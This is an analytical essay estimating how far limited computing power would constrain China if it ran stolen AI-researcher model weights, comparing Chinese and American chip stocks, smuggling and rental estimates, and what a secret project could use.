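# How far limited computing power would hold back a state running stolen AI researchers

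## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies use their own models for a growing share of AI research. An automated researcher, a model that could do most or all of a human researcher's work, would be an obvious target for theft by a rival state. Such a model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), an article for the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the number of weights in leading models in the trillions. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost.

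The model runs only on large numbers of specialised chips, which a thief does not get by copying the file. A state that stole an automated researcher would have to run it on chips it already had or could still buy, rent or smuggle. How much research the state could then do would depend on its compute, meaning the processing capacity of those chips. Compute would limit its research in two ways.

### Two limits

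Inference means running a trained model. The model writes its output in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and for every token the chips read weights from memory and calculate with them. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Many copies can share one set of chips, because the chips can read the weights once and use them for all the copies. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, explains that serving many requests at once gets the most work out of each chip but makes the service somewhat slower for each user.

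Running each copy faster can greatly reduce the total output of the same hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 49,000 tokens a second, or 32 for each request. With only five requests, each got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to about 800. Any estimate of how many copies a state could run therefore has to specify how fast the copies must be. Inference compute, the part of the state's compute that runs the copies, limits their number and speed together.

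The other limit is experiment compute, which determines how many ideas the researchers can test and at what scale. Researchers can seldom tell from a description whether a new way of training models will work, so they have to test it, usually by training one model with the change and another without it and comparing the two. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model's weights, and most experiments are training runs at reduced size. The final training run, which produces the model that people will use, requires separate compute. A state might have enough chips to run many copies of the AI researchers and still be able to test only a small fraction of the ideas they propose.

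Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and ten human researchers. Each researcher has one idea a week, testing an idea takes 100 chips for a week, and one idea in twenty works. The laboratory can run ten tests a week, so it tests every idea and finds an improvement every two weeks on average. If it had a thousand researchers but no more chips, they would produce a thousand ideas a week, and it could still test only ten. If it picked those ten at random, it would find improvements at the same average rate as before.

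Even that is generous, because it assumes human researchers, who do not run on chips. If the thousand researchers are copies of a stolen model and take up half of the chips, their laboratory can run only five tests a week. It then finds half as much as the laboratory with ten researchers. This is the reasoning behind the view that compute would matter most after a theft.

The extra researchers could still speed up progress, either by choosing better ideas to test or by using fewer chips per test. A thousand ideas a week should include about fifty good ones. If the researchers could recognise these in advance, and needed no chips themselves, all ten weekly tests would succeed, and the laboratory would find ten improvements a week, twenty times the old rate. Choosing better could not raise the rate any further, because ten tests can yield at most ten improvements. To exceed that, the laboratory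 would need smaller tests. If the researchers learned to get the same answer from ten chips instead of a hundred, it could run a hundred tests a week. People who disagree about whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research mostly disagree about whether, and how far, real researchers can do either of these things.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applies the same logic to programming. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a point. If coding originally took half of the time, even instant coding could at most double output. This limit depends heavily on the bottleneck being strict, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

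### What a chip count leaves out

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. For example, the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in one quarter of 2026. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, counts these as 2 million H100e, or about 2.5 each.

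The B300-equivalent (B300e) is the same kind of unit, based on Nvidia's newer B300. How many H100e it equals depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number in a calculation. In 8-bit arithmetic, one B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. In 4-bit arithmetic its lead is larger, because the H100 has no circuits for that format. Two analysts can therefore correctly convert the same stock of chips into different totals if they assume different formats.

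Both units measure arithmetic, in operations per second (FLOP/s). This can be badly misleading for inference, and the first reason is memory. A trillion weights at one byte each need 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it takes thirteen of them to hold the model. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four are enough. Each copy of the model also needs room for its context, the record of what it has read and written so far on its task, and a research agent that works for hours builds up a great deal of it. Elmeleegy describes the weights and the context as competing for limited capacity. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, also matters because a chip does no calculating while it waits for weights.

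A model spread over thirteen chips also needs fast links between them, since the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that takes memory and links into account. Nexithon Technologies reports two of its results. First, Nvidia sells the same generation of silicon in linked groups of eight chips and, under the name GB300, in linked groups of 72, and the larger group has about 1.9 times the inference capacity per chip. Second, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on the kind of work that AI agents do, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. A count in H100e would therefore understate the GB300's capacity for that work by a factor of about ten, though these are modelled figures for particular workloads.

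Software accounts for some of the rest. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reported that software improvements alone had quadrupled the performance per watt of Nvidia's GB200. Nexithon Technologies describe another test, in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius kept the agents' context in shared storage so that the chips did not have to recompute it. The same eight chips then produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. WEKA sells this kind of storage, which is a reason for caution about the size of the gain, but the storage did remove real waste, because 60% of the work of reading in context had been repetition without it.

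The errors do not cancel out, because a state whose chips are older, short of memory or poorly linked can run fewer copies than its H100e total suggests, while a rival with the newest systems can run many more. The gap also widens with time. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. H100e is a better guide for experiments, because training depends more on arithmetic. It is still imperfect, since much current training has the model attempt tasks and learn from the results, and the attempts are inference.

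### How far AI research is automated

By the end of 2026, the leading AI companies have handed a good part of their research over to AI, but none has handed over all of it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and divided the work into software engineering and research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. In engineering, the length of task that models can complete was doubling about every seven months. The evidence on taste was thinner, though in one open-ended safety project Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep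 than all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. All of them now think that such an AI will probably exist in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, which is much closer to ordinary research than a benchmark is, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

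Sources disagree on whether all this has sped up AI progress overall. In August IFP found that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up. METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and, according to Lifland and colleagues, estimated that the company is improving its models at about twice the historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, adds that the figure drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration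 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecast for 2027 is not independent support, since Lifland and colleagues name the METR estimate as the biggest single reason for it. Epoch's index has since moved slightly towards a speed-up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, though they call this "just one data point".

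Some acceleration now looks more likely than none, though this is weak evidence about a state that is short of chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR was looking at a company whose spending on compute is growing fourfold each year, by Epoch AI's count, so it was unlikely to find a compute bottleneck there.

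### Why China

China is the case to study because it combines a strong AI industry with a shortage of chips. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, so China has people who would know how to use a stolen model. It also has a long record of stealing American technology. Lohn thinks China's reasons for stealing AI were limited until recently and are growing, partly because companies now hold back some of their strongest models, so theft is the only way to find out what these can do. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights. It could not steal the hardware in this way. According to Bogaart and colleagues, only about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, against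 72% to the United States.

US export controls are one cause of that gap. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for selling China AI chips above certain levels of performance, and for selling it the machines to make advanced chips itself. The controls are meant to limit the compute available to Chinese AI developers and so preserve an American lead. IFP, which wants both restrictions tightened, argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research. Even if a state had already stolen the weights, the controls would still limit its access to the compute it lacked.

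China's supply of compute depends on its own factories and on smugglers as well as on American export controls. Washington loosened the controls on chips in late 2025, but according to Lohn's testimony, the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Beijing apparently prefers to build up its own chipmakers, even if that means shortages in the near term, and it may also fear depending on a supplier who could cut it off in a crisis. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of the chips that the controls forbid. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data that suggest $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia alone.

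## How much computing power China and the United States have

Nobody publishes a register of China's AI chips, and the people who smuggle chips or rent them out have reasons to keep quiet. Analysts estimate the total from company accounts, court papers, customs records and press reports, and fill the gaps with guesses. The most detailed count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote in the spring of 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

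### Counting the supply

Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made in China and rented in foreign data centres. The evidence is much better for some of these categories than for others.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
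| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations, a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, chip specifications |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Tenders, press reports, a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate of China's computing power, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings show roughly what they sold to China. Whenever the US government tightened its export controls, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that it could still sell there. Chinese buyers got about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. In the following year they got about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which had slower links between chips but could calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 they were based on. They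 then bought about 1.5 million H20s until April 2025.

It takes almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, so all 1.5 million add only 224,000 H100e to the total. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. If so, the H20s alone could do the work of 1.5 million H100s for a state running copies of a stolen AI researcher, and the 2.8 million total would be a serious undercount for that purpose.

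Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total. The rest comes from about ten smaller makers. The largest of these is probably Alibaba's T-Head, whose roughly 470,000 chips equal only 70,500 H100e. Zakaria converted all the chips to H100e using their makers' specifications, and it is an open question how closely Huawei's hardware and software match those specifications in practice.

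For smuggled chips, Zakaria began with a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. The 2025 figure of 312,000 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many thousands of times from a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity to see how the results vary. The results depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. When news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly plotted to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, Zakaria raised the lower limit on smuggling, and the 2025 median rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

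The range for the grand total is also questionable. Apart from rounding, it runs from the sum of the four lower ends in the table, 1.75 million, to the sum of the four upper ends, 4.8 million. Adding the ends this way makes the range too wide unless the estimates share a cause of error. The true total would be at the bottom only if all four estimates were too high by their full margin at once, which is unlikely if their errors are unrelated. But the range covers only the doubts that Zakaria put numbers on, and the article expresses confidence in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

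The one official figure for comparison comes from a speech on a Chinese government website, cited in a reader's comment under the article. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of AI compute at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations a second). An H100 does about one petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counted inside the country. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 0.8 million.

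### Working back from demand

The day after Zakaria's count appeared, ChinaTalk published a companion piece, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. In it, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it is evidently doing. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts did not compare results until both had finished.

Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, for example at night, so Corvino assumed that they are busy 55% of the time and got 431,000. For training, Corvino took the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek had disclosed for one model, raised the number by half in case of under-reporting, and scaled it up to cover all the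 country's developers. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so the training would take about 128,000 H100e. Finally, Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment, since others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298,000,000 ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

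The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and from ranges that others have proposed. Corvino thinks that anything from 10% to 30% is plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Even 15% would give 3.7 million, and 25% would give 2.2 million. It is therefore mostly luck that the two articles agree almost exactly, and Corvino allows that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

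The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 55% already allows for idle inference chips, and the four months a year already allow for training chips that wait between runs, but Corvino lists that same waiting among the reasons for the 20%. If 20% is the share of all chips at work at a given moment, only the compute in use should be divided by it. The compute in use is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year, and dividing that by 20% gives a total below 1.4 million.

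Still, China could hardly do the work that Corvino describes with fewer than about 558,000 H100e, the sum before the last division. Even this rough minimum depends on guesses about the work. The largest single item in inference, 50,000 H100e for business customers, assumes that Chinese companies use about 40% as much as American ones.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 200,000 higher than Zakaria's. Smuggled chips have to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch's researchers estimated the flow separately at each stage.

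For the supply-side estimate, the researchers collected a dozen alleged smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Nearly nine tenths of this comes from two cases, the Supermicro affair and one concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose data centres held some 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. They lowered the total because some allegations may be false or some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess is that 25% of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. They had no direct evidence for this rate, so they looked to tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the detection rates are about 25% and 33%. These adjustments gave an estimate of 530,000 H100e.

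The researchers also made an estimate from the buyers' end, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 distributors in 2024, some selling dozens of chips and some selling thousands. The researchers added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range. The published figure of 660,000 is a weighted combination of the two estimates.

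Most of the disagreement with ChinaTalk concerns 2025, for which Epoch's median is 280,000 chips and Zakaria's is 216,000. Epoch also assumed that about half of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, because the Financial Times had reported that these were the most sought after and the Supermicro indictment mentioned them. The higher count and better chips bring Epoch's figure for the year to 480,000 H100e, compared with Zakaria's 312,000. Each median lies well inside the other's range, but this only modestly supports either estimate, because both models draw on the CNAS estimate and Zakaria commented on Epoch's report.

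Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch's finding about smuggling through Malaysia comes from a mismatch in these records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Malaysia alone would then account for a little over a quarter of Epoch's median, though some of those servers may belong to cases already in the database.

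The choice between the two smuggling estimates has little effect on the national total. Using Epoch's median instead of Zakaria's raises the total from 2.8 million to about 3.1 million.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item in the ChinaTalk count. Zakaria listed the foreign data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, estimated a range of sizes for each, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would answer.

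In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tried to set upper and lower limits on the amount. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that the main American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted the chips that went to China or to companies with no cloud business, then those that leading American AI developers use. After sorting the smaller buyers further, King was left with about 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit if those reports are accurate, but nobody has measured it.

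In one public deal, a $1.2 billion contract gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers have reserved compute for five to seven years. All this was legal when the Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The law may have changed since. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, mentions a rule on remote access that the Commerce Department issued in November, after all of these estimates.

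Chinese companies appear able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models this way. Zakaria doubted that this would work because of the delay in communicating over long distances, but the chips mainly need to exchange data quickly with one another, and they can all be in the same building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing. For a state running a stolen model, the greater difficulty is that the chips' owner could cut off access and might notice what was running. A state that ruled out rented chips for this reason would have about 1.8 million of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e.

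### The American side

American companies disclose more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, mainly from the electrical power that they or their data centres draw. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are fairly wide, for example 1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI. OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as Zakaria counted inside China, and SpaceXAI was using about as much as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips ever smuggled there.

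A December 2026 study by Pilz and Khan compares the two countries' developers. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the five largest American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300e each, and the five largest Chinese developers have an average of 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% range of 6 to 18. A 90% range, like those given above, would be wider.

At the 8-bit rate of 2.5 H100e to one B300e, the American developers average about 3.4 million H100e and the Chinese developers about 325,000. The five American developers would have 17 million H100e in total, and the five Chinese ones 1.6 million. The American total is 2.8 times the 6.1 million H100e that Epoch's five developers had a year earlier. That growth is believable, since the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing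 capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The 8-bit rate is probably the right one, because in 4-bit arithmetic a B300 is worth at least five H100s, and the American total would have grown more than fivefold in a year.

The same growth makes it risky to compare counts from different dates. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million mostly covers chips that China had by the end of 2025, so it would not be surprising if five companies had more than half that amount a year later.

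### Why the ratio ranges from 3.5 to 49

Published ratios of American to Chinese computing power differ by more than a factor of ten. Most can be correct at the same time because they measure different things.

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One leading developer in each country | about 3.5 | Parrack |
| Five largest developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 | Pilz and Khan |
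| National capacity | about 7 | Freedom Frequency |
| Where chips have gone since 2022 | 7.2 | Epoch AI |
| National total, by who uses the chips | 8.1 | Pilz and Khan |
| National total | about 9 | Parrack |
| Five largest developers, by arithmetic | 10 | Pilz and Khan |
| National total, by where the chips are | 11 | Pilz and Khan |
| Projected ownership in 2026 | more than 20 | King |
| Chips made in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 | IFP |

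Pilz and Khan's two national figures differ because people in one country use chips located in another. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian by location and Chinese by use. If Chinese renting were the only difference, the fall in the US-to-China ratio from 11 by location to 8.1 by use would mean that renting adds about a third to the compute located in China. But American companies also use chips abroad, which raises the ratio by use, so renting probably adds more than that. In Zakaria's count, it adds 56%.

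The 72% and 10% shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are also based on where the chips are, and they include the chips that China makes itself. Epoch's researchers could work them out from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, and so appear in its export records. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is a little over half as powerful as the world average. According to the same report, the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 was 78%, so the gap was still widening. Dan Wang's figure of roughly seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, is close to Epoch's.

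The highest ratios compare new chips, not accumulated stock. China's stock includes the A100s, H800s and H20s that it bought while it legally could, but it now adds much less each year than the United States does. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. For chips made that year, IFP estimated an American advantage of 21 to 1 or 49 to 1, assuming China could neither import nor smuggle any. The two estimates differ only because the higher one uses 4-bit performance, and most of China's chips gain nothing from 4-bit arithmetic. IFP calculated that if the United States let China buy unlimited Nvidia H200s, the advantage would shrink to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1.

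The American lead is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. It falls from 10 times to 6.2 times, which means that the Chinese developers have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic as the American ones. The H20 must be part of the reason, since Nvidia designed it around the limit on arithmetic in the export controls. Huawei's chips also have more bandwidth relative to arithmetic. By ChinaTalk's conversion, an Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e, and it reads 3.2 terabytes a second from its memory. A B200 is worth 2.5 H100e and reads 8 terabytes a second. Per H100e, the Huawei chip therefore has about 4.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with 3.2 for the Nvidia chip.

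These bandwidth figures come from ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, which draws the opposite conclusion from them. The article imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them new and powerful, and the other has about 7 million weak ones. The article argues that the second country would run models badly because its chips would spend their time waiting for memory. That is true when comparing individual chips, but the example gives both countries the same total arithmetic capacity, and by the article's figures the second country, with its Huawei chips, would have more total bandwidth.

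The article's argument about the links between chips is better supported. Seven million weak chips have to exchange far more data with one another than 1.5 million strong ones, and links are much slower than memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's newest system connects its chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's. None of the ratios in the table accounts for communication between chips, so the American lead for large training runs is probably greater than they indicate.

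The sources also disagree about how concentrated China's compute is, and differing definitions don't explain the disagreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American compute at nine times China's, but a leading American laboratory's at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. For both to hold, the Chinese laboratory must have a much bigger share of its country's compute than the American one has. In Pilz and Khan's figures, the American lead is slightly larger between the countries' top five developers than between the countries as a whole, measured by use, so China's compute is, if anything, less concentrated. If a single Chinese company received stolen weights and divided its compute in the same way as its American rival, it could run nearly a third as many copies on Parrack's numbers, and about a tenth as many on Pilz and Khan's.

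Several of these analysts also advocate policies, which is a reason to check their assumptions. IFP campaigns for tighter export controls, and Zakaria wants to require cloud companies to identify their customers, an idea King is also exploring. Their advocacy does not push the estimates in one obvious direction, because a supporter of export controls can cite a large American lead as evidence that the controls work or a large Chinese total as evidence that they leak. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has the opposite interest, since Nvidia wants to sell to China. He argues that China already has enough compute to build leading models, partly because it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream chips". ChinaTalk points out that this figure seems to refer to the kind of chip used in cars and washing machines.

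### From chips on paper to chips at work

All these totals count chips sold, made or smuggled, including some that no longer work. ChinaTalk made no deduction for chips that have burnt out. Smuggled chips are a particular concern because Nvidia will not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. The totals also give little information about where the chips are. A hundred thousand chips in one building can train a large model together, but if they were spread across fifty buildings, they might be useful only for running copies of a model and for smaller experiments.

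The totals also don't show how many of the chips are free. Corvino guesses that only a fifth are in use at any moment. If that is correct, a state with a stolen model could use the idle ones without taking compute away from anybody. But some of that idle capacity is in crates or half-finished data centres, and some is reserved for the busiest hours of the day. If most of the operational chips are already busy, the state would have to take them from companies that use them to serve customers and train their own models.

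## How much of China's computing power one secret project could use

Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese users have access to about 2 million B300e of compute, about a third of it in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million each, so a Chinese project that could use all 2 million to run stolen AI researchers would have slightly more compute than either company. No project could use all of it, and how much it could use depends on where the chips are, who controls them and what they are being used for now.

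Two million B300-equivalents are 5 million H100-equivalents, well above ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. A year's growth could explain the difference, but if it explains only part, Pilz and Khan's figures for China may be too high.

### Chips in other countries

A cautious project would avoid rented chips, because their owners could inspect the machines or cut off access, and American owners might have to if the US government demanded it. That would leave about 1.33 million B300e inside China, or 74% of what OpenAI has.

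For running copies, China's capacity is probably more than 74% of OpenAI's, because its chips have more memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. If this advantage is 1.6-fold across the whole country, as it is for China's five largest developers, the chips inside China have slightly more total bandwidth than OpenAI's.

The project could also benefit indirectly from rented chips that it could not safely use itself. Chinese companies could move their own work to rented chips in Malaysia, freeing their chips at home for the stolen model. Alibaba and ByteDance already train commercial models abroad, though the state would be unlikely to send its surveillance data there.

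### Chips that already serve customers

Corvino's figure for serving customers, 431,000 H100e, is about 172,000 B300e, or 13% of the compute inside China. Subtracting it leaves about 1.16 million.

The estimate dates from the spring of 2026, and demand has been rising fast. In June, Xie Zefeng (2026) reported in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a column on the Chinese site DoNews, that ByteDance planned to buy 50,000 chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar CoreX to run its chatbot Doubao. If the computing power needed to serve customers tripled during the year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI compute grows, it would now be roughly 520,000 B300e, leaving about 820,000 for the project.

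The state could take more computing power by ordering companies to drop services. Recommendation feeds and video generation do little for national security, but companies such as ByteDance depend on them, and hundreds of millions of users would notice if they stopped. Companies could give up their training chips with less public notice. They would also lose less if the stolen model were well ahead of their own, since the models they were training would be out of date before release.

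OpenAI's 1.8 million B300e include the chips that serve its customers. A project with 820,000 B300e and no customers might therefore have as much compute for research as OpenAI, or more.

### Chips divided among firms

The calculations so far count every firm's chips as available to the project. Pilz and Khan's figures for individual companies show how much the results depend on that assumption.

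| Compute | B300e | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open to Chinese users | 2 million | 111% |
| All chips inside China | 1.33 million | 74% |
| Five largest Chinese developers together | 650,000 | 36% |
| Seed, ByteDance's AI research division | 350,000 | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 2% |

ByteDance's Seed has more than half of the five largest developers' combined compute, and the other four average only 75,000 B300e each. About two thirds of the compute available to Chinese users is outside these five developers.

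Even the figure for ByteDance is probably too high for a secret project. If a third of Seed's compute is abroad, the same share as for China overall, about 233,000 B300e remain in China, or 13% of what OpenAI has. The number could well be lower, because ByteDance is involved in the largest known cluster that Chinese companies rent, in Johor. DeepSeek, which has been among the most capable Chinese laboratories, would have to run a stolen model on one fiftieth of OpenAI's compute.

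To get more computing power, the Chinese government could order rival companies to pool their chips, as it does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, where it gathers much of the country's compute in one guarded zone. Not all the chips would have to move, because copies of the model can run on any suitable group of chips. But every additional site would need its own copy of the weights and its own engineers, who would learn what they were running. The 1.33 million is therefore closer to what China could use in an open national mobilisation than in secret.

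### Horinger from above

Satellite images give an idea of how scattered the chips are. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much computing equipment a building can hold.

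The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have so few cooling towers that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye left them out and counted four buildings in the other two zones. Together, these four can support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another, coloured ghosts around the fans indicate that they are turning. From signs like these, Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running, and they expected the fourth to start by December.

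Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the kinds of chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave them about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in all, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They checked the result against Huawei's sales. Horinger would have taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

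SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. This gap is much larger than the one between the national totals, because American companies have more compute and have also put far more of it in one place.

Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal about 32,000 B300e. This is nearly as much as DeepSeek's total, but only 2.4% of the compute inside China. It would take about 40 more sites like Horinger to hold the rest. After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's site in Wuhu and the data-centre company VNET's site in Ulanqab. Most of the chips must therefore be in smaller data centres, unless the search missed some large ones.

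This is mostly an inconvenience for running copies, but it limits experiments that train large models. If Horinger is close to the largest site in China, the biggest experiment the project could run at one site would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute.

### Chips that are hard to link or keep working

A stolen American model would come with software written for American chips, and the project would have to adapt it to run on Huawei's. Even Chinese laboratories have had trouble with such work. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek was still producing most of its tokens on Western hardware. Xie found in June 2026 that Chinese companies used domestic chips mainly to serve users and only for marginal tasks in training.

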